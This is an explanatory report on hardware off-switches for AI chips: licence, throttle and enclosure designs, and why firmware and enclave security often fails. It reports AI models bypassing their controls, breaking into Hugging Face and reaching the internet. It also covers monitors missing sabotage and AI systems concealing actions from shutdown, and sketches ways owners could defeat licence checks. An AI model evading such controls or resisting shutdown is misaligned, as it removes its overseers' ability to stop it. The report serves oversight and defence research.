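# What the history of firmware and privileged-mode exploits says about hardware off-switches for AI

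## What a hardware off-switch is and what it depends on

A hardware off-switch for AI is a mechanism in an AI chip, or attached to one, that stops or slows the chip when an authority withdraws its approval or does not renew it. These chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that train and run large AI models in data centres. Some supporters want the switch to keep export controls and treaties enforceable after the chips leave the factory. Others want a last resort for stopping an AI system that its operators can no longer control.

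*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty proposed mechanisms and classed chip off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. An off-switch needs firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a device and runs beneath the operating system), a protected place for secret keys, and a check that the chip's owner cannot skip. PCs, phones and servers have had versions of all three for about twenty years, and security researchers have been breaking them and publishing the results for most of that time. Those results are the closest available substitute for test data on an off-switch.

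### Company, data-centre and chip switches

In public debate in 2026, people use "kill switch" for things that have little in common. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes the general idea as an emergency shutdown system that lets an organisation quickly stop the processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event, as safety systems do at refineries and chemical plants. With AI, the stop can come from the company that runs the model, the data centre or the chip.

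A company switch is a procedure supported by some software. OpenAI overhauled its own after July 2026, when several of its models bypassed their controls during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In its August account of the breach, OpenAI describes automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to need no human, but it was still some way from that in September, when an agent in training reached the internet. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the alert came within minutes. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about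 two and a half hours later.

Anthropic has focused on whether its monitors detect sabotage. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and the monitors caught only eight every time. An off-switch that depends on a monitor's alarm would not be triggered by the attacks the monitor misses.

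The July breach also prompted a bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users and shut a system down. It covers systems that a company offers to others, whose computing would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost the company $20 million a day. The department would then have to verify compliance by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic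 review.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives the sponsors' argument that no current rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervention. The bill lets companies choose the means and sets no requirement for chips. Its definition of an incident leaves out structured testing. But the breach that prompted the bill began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). At the end of November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended.

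Kill switch legislation looks unlikely to pass the Senate. Senator John Kennedy's rival measure would let the companies control the switch, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move forward. California's governor has ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have still not made clear who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

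With a data-centre switch, someone cuts the power or network to the building. Cloud providers already use a milder form when they suspend a customer's account or withhold accelerators, and Ansari rates it as deployable now. This works only on the provider's own machines, so a customer can move to a provider in another country, and a company that owns its hardware is unaffected. A full cut is hard to achieve because strong AI systems run across many machines and, as Axios puts it, there is no single plug to pull. Operators also design data centres to survive the loss of any one component, and the company behind a model may not control all the sites that run it. A technician can cut the power by hand at the circuit breaker, but operators can also switch servers off remotely through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that controls power and firmware.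 A command sent this way depends on the BMC's own firmware.

Company and data-centre switches both need someone to act, and they fail if the stop command doesn't arrive. Designs for chip switches usually require the chip to hold an operating licence, a signed, time-limited approval, and the chip halts or slows down by itself when the licence runs out. Cutting the chip off from the network only stops it from getting new licences, so an attacker who wants to keep it running has to forge a licence, reuse an old one or get past the check. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed a licence of this kind in 2024 and said that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them.

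Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. Ansari also considers remotely disabling chips politically speculative, because countries that import chips would resist leaving that power with the few countries that produce them.

### The layers beneath a program

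A computer's software runs in layers, and each layer has more control over the machine than the one above it. Engineers sometimes call these layers rings and number them. Ordinary applications run in ring 3, the core of the operating system runs in ring 0, and the layers below that have negative numbers.

| Layer | What it does | Its power over the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Runs ordinary programs, including the software around an AI model | None |
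| Operating system | Shares out memory, files and devices among programs | Can read or change any program |
| Hypervisor | Runs several operating systems on one machine, as cloud providers do | Can read or change any system it hosts |
| System Management Mode (SMM) | Handles power and hardware control on x86 processors, the family in most PCs and servers | Can suspend everything above it and work unseen |
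| Separate management processors | Run their own firmware next to the main processor | Can often reach memory, network or power without the main processor |
| Boot ROM | Holds the first code a chip runs, fixed at manufacture | Controls which firmware starts, and so everything after it |

Suppose an ordinary program checks a chip's licence. The program gets the date from the operating system, which can supply a false one. The operating system also manages the program's memory, so anyone who controls the operating system can rewrite the program to make the check always pass. If the check moves into the operating system, whoever controls the hypervisor can defeat it in the same ways. The problem repeats at each lower layer because software cannot independently verify what the layer beneath it reports.

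A flaw in one layer therefore affects the layers above it. A flaw in an application can leave the operating system sound, but a flaw in the boot ROM puts every layer in doubt, and the manufacturer cannot rewrite the ROM in chips it has already sold. All the layers depend on some part at the bottom that has to be assumed correct, which engineers call the root of trust.

Most of the historical evidence comes from five technologies on or beside this ladder. The oldest is System Management Mode (SMM), which Intel has put in its mainline processors since 1993. When the processor receives a special interrupt, which the operating system cannot block, it suspends normal work and runs firmware from memory that should be closed to everything else. One of SMM's routine uses is shutting down an overheating machine. Intel's Management Engine (ME) is a separate processor in the company's chipsets with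 its own closed firmware, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) has a similar role in servers.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is outside the ladder. It is a chip or firmware component that stores keys and records what software the computer started with, but it cannot stop that software. Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, are protected areas of the processor meant to keep code and data safe from the operating system, the hypervisor and even the machine's owner. The last of the five, the baseband processor, runs a phone's modem. It has to process messages from the mobile network before anything else on the phone has checked them. A chip that receives licences over a network would have to do something similar.

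AI accelerators have their own layers of security. Ansari reports that the root of trust on Nvidia's H100 consists of keys that the manufacturer fuses into the GPU. The chip checks its firmware at start-up and issues reports on its own state. An enclave in the server's main processor verifies those reports, so the accelerator's security depends partly on the server.

### Signatures, checks and ways round them

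Nearly every protection in this field relies on digital signatures. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key's holder signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot use that key to sign a new message. A chip could therefore use the public key to check that a licence is genuine, without containing anything that would let its owner forge one.

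A signature does not show that a message is new, so an owner could store a valid licence and present it again. To prevent this, the chip generates a nonce (a number used once), the authority signs it together with the licence, and the chip rejects a licence that carries any other number. Firmware with a valid signature can also contain a serious flaw, because a signature does not guarantee the quality of what is signed.

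Secure boot uses signatures to control what a device runs at start-up. The boot ROM runs the first piece of firmware only if it was signed with an approved key. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Attestation lets a remote verifier check the result. The device signs a statement of its hardware and the software it is running, using a key that is meant never to leave it, and the verifier compares the statement with what it expects. Attestation depends on that key staying secret, because an attacker who extracts it can sign false statements on any computer, and the verifier cannot tell them from true ones.

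An attacker can exploit a chip's physical behavior even when its cryptography is mathematically sound. A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use or other physical effects of a computation. If a chip's current draw depends even slightly on the value of each secret bit, enough measurements will reveal the key. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip, for instance by altering its voltage, to cause an error. An error while the chip is checking a signature can make it accept an invalid one, so the attacker doesn't need the key.

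### Who the attacker is

How much access an attack requires often matters more than how ingenious it is. A remote attacker can reach the machine only through a network or software running on it, perhaps with the rights of an ordinary user or an administrator. An attacker who holds the machine can open it, measure it, replace its parts and take as long as necessary. Physical access to a PC usually means that the attacker stole it, but it may be the normal case for an off-switch, since the person with most reason to defeat the switch could be the chip's lawful owner. The H100's protections do not fit that situation well, because Nvidia designed them for clouds in which several customers share hardware. Ansari quotes a report in which the research organisation RAND says they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

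Ansari sorts possible adversaries by their means. Commercial evaders, who want to escape licence costs or reporting duties, mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak secure boot or a mistake in the licence check. Existing techniques can in principle stop them. Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries can add selected physical attacks. Equipment for measuring power use or disturbing voltage is on the open market, which is a particular worry for designs that scatter very small security circuits across the chip. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits.

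On Ansari's account, that last kind of work does not scale, because treating thousands of chips one at a time is implausibly expensive even for a state. The greater danger from states is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari concludes that an off-switch need not be perfect. Against evaders and non-state groups, it has to be tamper-resistant, meaning that interference is hard or destroys the device's function. It only has to be resistant enough that defeating it costs more than complying. Against states, which will succeed on some chips, it should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. The model is nuclear inspection, which aims to detect cheating and cannot physically prevent it.

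The argument from scale holds for attacks that someone must repeat on every chip, but not for a common-cause flaw, which is one error shared by every copy of a component. A state laboratory might spend a year and ruin a dozen chips to find a mistake in the licence check. If the attack works through software alone, a commercial evader can use it on ten thousand chips the week after it leaks. Ansari's tiers describe the means needed to discover a weakness, but exploiting a known one can require far less.

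An AI system is a fourth case. It can't physically touch the hardware, so it starts as a remote attacker, but it may already be running on the machine that the switch is supposed to stop. Drafters of legislation have begun to allow for this. The incidents that would trigger the U.S. Congress bill include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and a system's concealment of its actions from a shutdown mechanism. An AI system that could persuade or pay a person to touch the hardware would no longer be limited to remote attacks.

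### Whether the record carries over

The history of exploits on PCs, phones and servers may indicate how AI chips would fare, because an off-switch would need functions that those devices also rely on, and an accelerator such as the H100 already performs several of them in much the same way. Ansari treats the repeated side-channel and fault-injection attacks on Intel's SGX enclaves as a warning for AI governance.

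AI chips differ from PCs in ways that could make an off-switch either easier or harder to secure. A circuit that only checks licences could be far smaller than the Management Engine, with fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. Large numbers of accelerators sit in a limited set of buildings, which inspectors could visit, whereas they could never visit all the world's laptops. But most PC owners want their machine's protections to hold, while the owner of a licensed chip may want them to fail and can afford to pay for an attack. Ansari also doubts that protections which worked under the assumptions of a data centre would hold in devices in the field, and the same caution applies to inferring from field devices to data centres.

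The record is biased because it contains only the flaws that somebody looked for, found and chose to publish. A component with few known flaws may be well made or may have attracted little attention, and attacks that states keep secret do not appear. A count of broken products therefore proves little. An attack that required a laboratory and destroyed the chip is weak evidence against an off-switch in an inspected data centre. An attack is very strong evidence if it needed only an administrator's password, went unnoticed for ten years and worked on every unit sold.

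## The view that hardware off-switches can be made to hold

Supporters of hardware off-switches argue that chip makers already sell most of the necessary parts and could strengthen them within a few years. They rarely claim that today's chips could resist a determined owner, but they argue that a switch can be worth having even if it can be broken. Their designs differ mainly in where the licence check takes place and what happens when somebody tampers with it.

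### Operating licences and offline licensing

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made this case in *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), which starts from functions already in wide use. iPhones have on-chip mechanisms that block unauthorised applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games rely on a TPM to prevent cheating. CNAS proposed adding a hardened security module to every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. It could also require an operating licence for that particular chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The issuer could decline to renew the licence if the owner had acquired the chip in breach of export controls or refused a legally required check on its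 use.

Forced updates matter to this argument because researchers will probably find flaws after the chips have gone on sale, and an owner who wants to escape the licence has no reason to install a fix. Under the CNAS design, the chip would stop working with old firmware, so the owner would have to install the fix to keep using the chip. But an update cannot correct a mistake in the permanent circuits, and an owner who has already used a flaw to disable the module can ignore the next update.

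The development estimate that Ansari cites comes from CNAS, which estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the technology against a well-resourced attacker who possesses the hardware. Firmware updates could first add an early form of licence to exported chips. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, and later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing. CNAS also wanted the US government to invite outsiders to attack the mechanisms, starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips.

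RAND published a similar proposal in the same month under the name "offline licensing". Its lead author, Gabriel Kulp, later co-wrote a fuller description with other hardware specialists. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence allows a fixed amount of computing, and the meter counts how much the chip has done. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows or stops the chip until a new licence arrives. In RAND's version, as Ansari reports it, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its performance, so a one-day job would take more than three months.

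Intel already runs a similar system, On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. This shows that a manufacturer can build and run such a system commercially, but it is weaker evidence that the system would be secure. Someone who defeats Intel's lock saves some money, whereas O'Gara and colleagues expect that evading an AI licence could bring a significant economic or military advantage.

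The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or clock cycles, and modern GPUs already measure many of these. Clock cycles are easy to count and correlate fairly well with the work done in training. Using several meters would make it harder to cheat by tampering with one. Besides a signature, each licence would carry a serial number higher than the last, so that the owner could not use it twice, and the chip's permanent device number, so that it worked only on that chip.

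The chip can check all of this without a network connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that licences could even be delivered physically, which would let the scheme cover data centres that their owners deliberately keep offline. The authority's private key is then the most valuable object in the system. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key is in effect the governing authority, so the choice of holder, whether a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives, is a central assumption of the design.

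### Why silence has to mean off

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that refusing to renew a time-limited licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device. A stolen chip in a shielded room would never receive a stop command, but it would still stop when its licence ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) compares this to a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go.

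The drawback is that the authority cannot take back an allowance the chip already holds, so a chip with a one-day licence may run for another day after the authority decides to stop it. That could easily be slower than the two and a half hours OpenAI's staff took to stop their agent in September. Licences are better suited to enforcing export controls or a treaty, where a delay of a day or a week may be acceptable, than to stopping an AI system in an emergency.

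Short licences would reduce the delay but make lawful users more dependent on the authority, because their chips would also stop if its network failed. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently, so the authority would also need encrypted copies in several places.

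### Thousands of small locks

The CNAS module is a single component, and an attacker who gets past it has the whole chip. Petrie had earlier proposed a licence check in firmware, which would be the quickest to deploy but has the same weakness against sophisticated physical attacks. His September 2025 design instead scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block works independently and goes through the same cycle:

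1. The block generates a random nonce, and the chip sends it to the authority, probably through the owner.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.
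5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip's logic that it controls.

The logic attached to each block can be very simple, such as performing additions or sending data left or right depending on one digit of its address. Errors in any part of the chip would spoil the overall computation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic attached to them. Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

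The nonce has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a million chips had a thousand blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.65 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would then be about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie's count of licences is ten times too high for these inputs, but this makes no practical difference.) The result depends on the nonces being truly random, so Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker biases one.

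The blocks would take up little room. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, for which Petrie cites a published design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is at most 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would add about 0.5% to the chip's area, if transistor count is a fair guide to area.

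Ansari considers Petrie's figure of 40,000 transistors per block tight. Smart cards and payment terminals have needed extra circuitry to resist side-channel attacks and fault injection, and Petrie's figure does not include comparable protection. But even if each block were three times as large, ten thousand of them would use only 1.5% of the H100's transistors. Design and testing are probably more serious problems than transistor count. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout, and a faulty block could stop a lawful user's chip.

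The design relies on thousands of separate security circuits in each chip to resist physical attack. An attacker with equipment for editing circuits would need to make thousands of precise edits on every chip, and Petrie would place the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a misplaced edit would ruin the chip. An attacker who disturbed the voltage would have to cause the right error in thousands of circuits, which could run their checks at random times. The main version of the block holds only a public key, so it contains no secret that could leak through a side channel.

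Adding more copies of the same block doesn't protect against a design flaw they all share, so Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip. Some could replace the random nonce with a permanent counter, and others could use different signature methods, including ones meant to resist quantum computers.

One kind would use no cryptography. The block and the authority would share 10,000 secret bits, and the block would request 50 of them at random for each licence. Petrie allows for roughly 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the rest, which leaves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block took a second over each attempt, trying them all would take about a year.

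A mixture of blocks would force an attacker to find several unrelated flaws, provided that different teams designed the blocks independently. An attacker who stole the signing keys could still unlock chips without attacking the hardware. To limit the damage, Petrie proposes using separate keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

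*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, Princeton University, July 2026) describes how a chip could be slowed down on command. Ma and Forzani argue that a full shutdown is too drastic when nobody is sure how serious the threat is, because it also halts harmless work on the same chip. They propose small circuits that restrict the chip's access to its own memory, and they tested the idea in a simulation of an Nvidia A100.

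The effect depends on what the AI model is doing. A language model first processes the user's prompt and then generates its answer piece by piece. When Ma and Forzani cut the size of a shared on-chip memory, the L2 cache, to an eighth, prompt processing slowed by 80% while answer generation slowed by only 3%. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond had the opposite effect, with an 80% loss in generation and 3% in prompt processing. An authority that wanted to slow both would need to combine mechanisms. Even the slowest to take effect needed only about 80,000 clock cycles, which at the A100's speed is 57 microseconds. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units.)

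An 80% cut makes a task take five times as long, a much milder slowdown than RAND's hundredfold one. Ma and Forzani want to gain time for an investigation. They assume that an AI agent may control the host computer's software and that a hostile person may hold the chip, but that neither can alter its circuits. Their throttle would therefore need protection from such changes, which other designs try to provide.

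It would also need a trigger, for which Ma and Forzani give two options. The first is a signed command from an outside authority, which the owner could block like any other stop command. A throttle that engaged automatically when a licence expired would avoid this problem. The second is a detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour by the model, which would depend on a better understanding of what happens inside AI models.

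### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts the licence check in a separate processor sealed in with the AI chip. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 reports on it.

The separate processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect, encrypt or block whatever passes in either direction. Its firmware could allow the owner to prove facts about the chip's use, such as how much computing went into training a model, or enforce rules, such as requiring an operating licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest the licence requirement could apply to all use of the chip or only to particular actions, such as very large training runs.

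No single government would have to control the rules. The processor could accept a firmware update only if enough members of a named group of states had signed it, and block the AI chip if the owner went too long without updating, perhaps three months. To limit the authority's power, a chip without a licence could fall back to basic permissions, such as permission to work in small clusters. But it would be hard to force owners to update those permissions, so a loophole in them might last as long as the chip.

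A guarantee processor separate from the AI chip could be simple enough for outsiders to audit, and its makers could publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider using three such processors, each from a different manufacturer, which would compare results and go with the majority, so that one manufacturer's backdoor would not be enough to get a forbidden operation approved. However, someone could divert AI chips before a factory adds the guarantee processor. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention a possible remedy: pairing the two cryptographically so that the AI chip cannot work without its own guarantee processor.

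The design then depends on the enclosure. A fine conductive mesh could surround the components, and sensors would detect a change in its electrical properties if anyone cut or moved it. The system would then wipe its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, because a hacker might otherwise be able to destroy a whole data centre's chips.

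O'Gara and colleagues list further responses. The simplest is to delete a key that the chip needs to start, as some commercial security modules already do. The system could also erase the calibration data for the chip's connections, or physically destroy the silicon with high voltage, acid or a thin layer of flammable material. The sensors need power even during shipping, so an enclosure would need a battery. Alternatively, the system could derive the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damaging the enclosure would then make the key unrecoverable, even with the power off.

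Some evidence suggests that enclosures can work. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, four products from IBM and a company called Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM device had been broken. But the makers publish little about their protections, so few outsiders may have been able to attack them. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how well the products would withstand a state-backed attacker.

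AI chips are also much harder to enclose than the small processors in those products, because they draw hundreds of watts and the enclosure has to let the heat out without letting tools in. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues gives a rough calculation for a chip that produces 700 watts beneath two centimetres of solid copper. The chip would be about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the enclosure, or 62 °C if the outside is at 20 °C. That is manageable, but the calculation leaves out the sensing layer and the joints between materials that a real enclosure would also need.

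False alarms are another difficulty. If each enclosure raised one false alarm per century, a cluster of 100,000 separately enclosed chips would still have almost three a day. If each alarm destroyed a chip worth thousands of dollars, owners might not accept even this rate. Putting many chips in one enclosure would reduce the number of alarms, but each would affect more hardware. It would also complicate repairs and give an attacker more chips for each enclosure defeated.

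Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They have moved away from the original concept, in which devices would enforce agreed rules with no inspections and no register of owners. That would require almost flawless technology, and they think nobody could justify trusting the devices that much before they had been widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need to know who owned the chips and where they were.

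### When evidence of tampering is enough

The more modest form of the supporters' case is that the switch itself can be weaker if the plan includes inspections. Ansari argues this by analogy with nuclear inspection. CNAS likewise calls tamper-evident chips a promising next step that may be enough where inspectors can occasionally visit.

Inspectors can detect large-scale tampering by examining a small random sample of chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and has secretly unlocked 10,000 of them. If inspectors examine 50 chips at random and can reliably recognise tampering, the chance that they find at least one unlocked chip is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If the owner has unlocked only 1,000, inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips for a 95% chance. The seals do not have to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it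 would be difficult to do so on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing, especially with cameras running all day, which many data centres already have.

The cost argument also depends on how many chips the attacker can unlock with the same money. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If it spent the whole budget on 10,000 chips, each would cost $100,000 to unlock, but if the same money bought a method that worked on a million chips, the cost would fall to $1,000 each. Petrie's thousands of blocks and flexHEG's individual enclosures are both meant to keep the cost per chip high by making the attacker repeat most of the work.

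Supporters of tamper evidence accept that it has limits. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for checking what an owner has already done with the chips. For a promise about future use, they want a response that disables the chip before the owner can get round the check. Otherwise, an owner willing to be caught could break the seals and start a forbidden training run that same day. Ansari adds that nuclear inspectors work with the consent of member states and cannot disable a facility remotely. Evidence of tampering deters an owner only if inspectors can get in and someone will act on what they find. It would do little to stop an AI system that was already out of control.

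### What exists and how long the rest would take

The published hardware is much less advanced than the designs. In August 2024 a team was building a flexHEG proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but it was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements, according to the 2024 report. Petrie and Aarne later described a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, which could help verify how an owner uses the chip but is far from being a secure switch. Ma and Forzani's throttle has run only in simulation, and Petrie's paper on security blocks presents a design with no test results. The supporters' case therefore rests mainly on engineering arguments and parts that have worked in other products.

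Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years. Once the new chips were on sale, another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older ones stopped being useful for the most advanced AI development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the switch would cover advanced development between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. Slower growth in chip production would delay this, because the older chips would remain a significant share of the total for longer.

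Quicker options offer less protection. A company could fit a guarantee processor to existing equipment, for example by replacing the network card or the BMC, but an attacker might find it easier to disconnect. New firmware could make existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. This would probably need substantial help from the chip designers, because secure boot accepts only firmware they have signed. The firmware approach would also inherit any weakness in the chip's hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a physical attack on secure boot could let the owner load firmware without the licence check.

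## The views against relying on hardware off-switches

Critics of hardware off-switches make two objections. Some expect a determined owner to defeat the switch, because researchers have already defeated many of the security features it would rely on. Others worry that whoever controlled a working switch, or stole control of it, could shut down computers that other people depend on. Both objections could apply to the same chip if only some owners could bypass the switch. For example, a smuggler with a laboratory might get round a licence check that a small cloud company could not, and the switch would then mainly restrict owners who posed no danger.

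### Six reasons to expect failure

Researchers who would like the technology to succeed give the fullest version of the first objection. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) used published research and 18 expert interviews to study how rival states could check each other's large-scale AI development. One option they consider is a "compliance-locked" chip, which combines RAND's offline licensing with signed records of the chip's work and blocks anything forbidden. They conclude that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and they list six challenges.

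They start with the track record of hardware security, which they call mixed at best. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly bypassed leading companies' protections. In 2020, a graduate student broke Intel's TPM with a laptop. Secure boot has failed on Android phones and on devices from Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for root of trust and confidential computing (running code in secure enclaves). A specialist told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a component dedicated to security functions) they had been able to get hold of.

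This evidence is less one-sided than it sounds. The count of 55 flaws does not show how many would have let an owner skip a licence check, and it partly reflects how hard people looked. The specialist's remark is also hard to reconcile with Petrie and Aarne's report that nobody had publicly broken the four highly certified products. Baker and colleagues themselves cite the iPhone as an example of improved security. Owners often broke its secure boot in the early 2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones with software several years out of date.

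Chip companies also do little to find flaws in their products before an attacker does. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware makers rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, which could mean that the staff are good or that few outsiders were looking. Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw, while the attacker in Petrie's analysis has a budget of $1 billion. Several of the experts recommended a dedicated security module, which leading AI chips lack. On Nvidia's GPUs, a processor with broader duties handles security.

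A third challenge is that security often slows chips down, and customers buy AI chips for their performance. One expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to accept this tradeoff, and repairs can also delay a product's release. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay from a forum of secure-enclave users, reports that Intel's SGX enclaves once protected against attackers who replay old memory contents, but Intel removed the protection because it slowed the processor.

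The essay concludes that if enclaves have failed because few customers demanded strong security, and the missing protections have existed for years, then stronger demand could produce much better enclaves. A legal requirement for off-switches might create some of this, but that demand would come from governments. The customers paying for the chips would still want speed, and some might prefer a weak off-switch.

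The next two challenges concern whom the authority has to trust. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side might have to rely on chips that the other side's companies had designed or made, and a hostile supplier could hide a weakness at either stage. Baker and colleagues think extensive disclosure of designs and physical checks on finished chips might address this. The second challenge is that a chip's owner may control the building, the network and the rest of the server. Tamper-evident cameras and careful design could help in a declared data centre, but a smuggled chip would not be under inspectors' cameras.

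Finally, a manufacturer usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Nvidia's sales have grown rapidly since then. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Some of these challenges are likely to last longer than others. A company could hire outside attackers and add a security module to its next design, but the owner will still control the chip's surroundings whatever the company does. Baker and colleagues regard the last four challenges as inherent in high-performance chips. They also think it is particularly difficult to have one chip both do the AI work and enforce the rules on it, because improving the security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product. They expect that, without a major effort, the chips will have unfixable flaws that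 let owners get around the rules, although they allow that existing features might turn out to be secure enough.

Baker and colleagues propose not depending on the chip. A separate device, such as a network tap or the guarantee processor in flexHEG, could have simpler hardware and a supply chain that both sides had checked. States could also use power sensors, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider the measures that rely on people the most ready to use. They expect owners to be able to get round both on-chip mechanisms and separate devices until much more research is done. Lennart Heim, a co-author, has separately urged supporters of hardware mechanisms to temper their enthusiasm.

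The two camps therefore largely agree about today's hardware. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour hardware mechanisms, also list protection against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an unsolved problem. The camps disagree mostly about whether a few years of serious work would solve it.

### Nvidia's case against any switch

Nvidia's objection would stand even if nobody could bypass the switch. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its chips. Fortune (2025) reported that their statement mentioned a call by U.S. lawmakers for tracking functions in advanced chips sold abroad. The lawmakers' bill had not yet moved through Congress, but it had already given a foreign government a reason to question American hardware.

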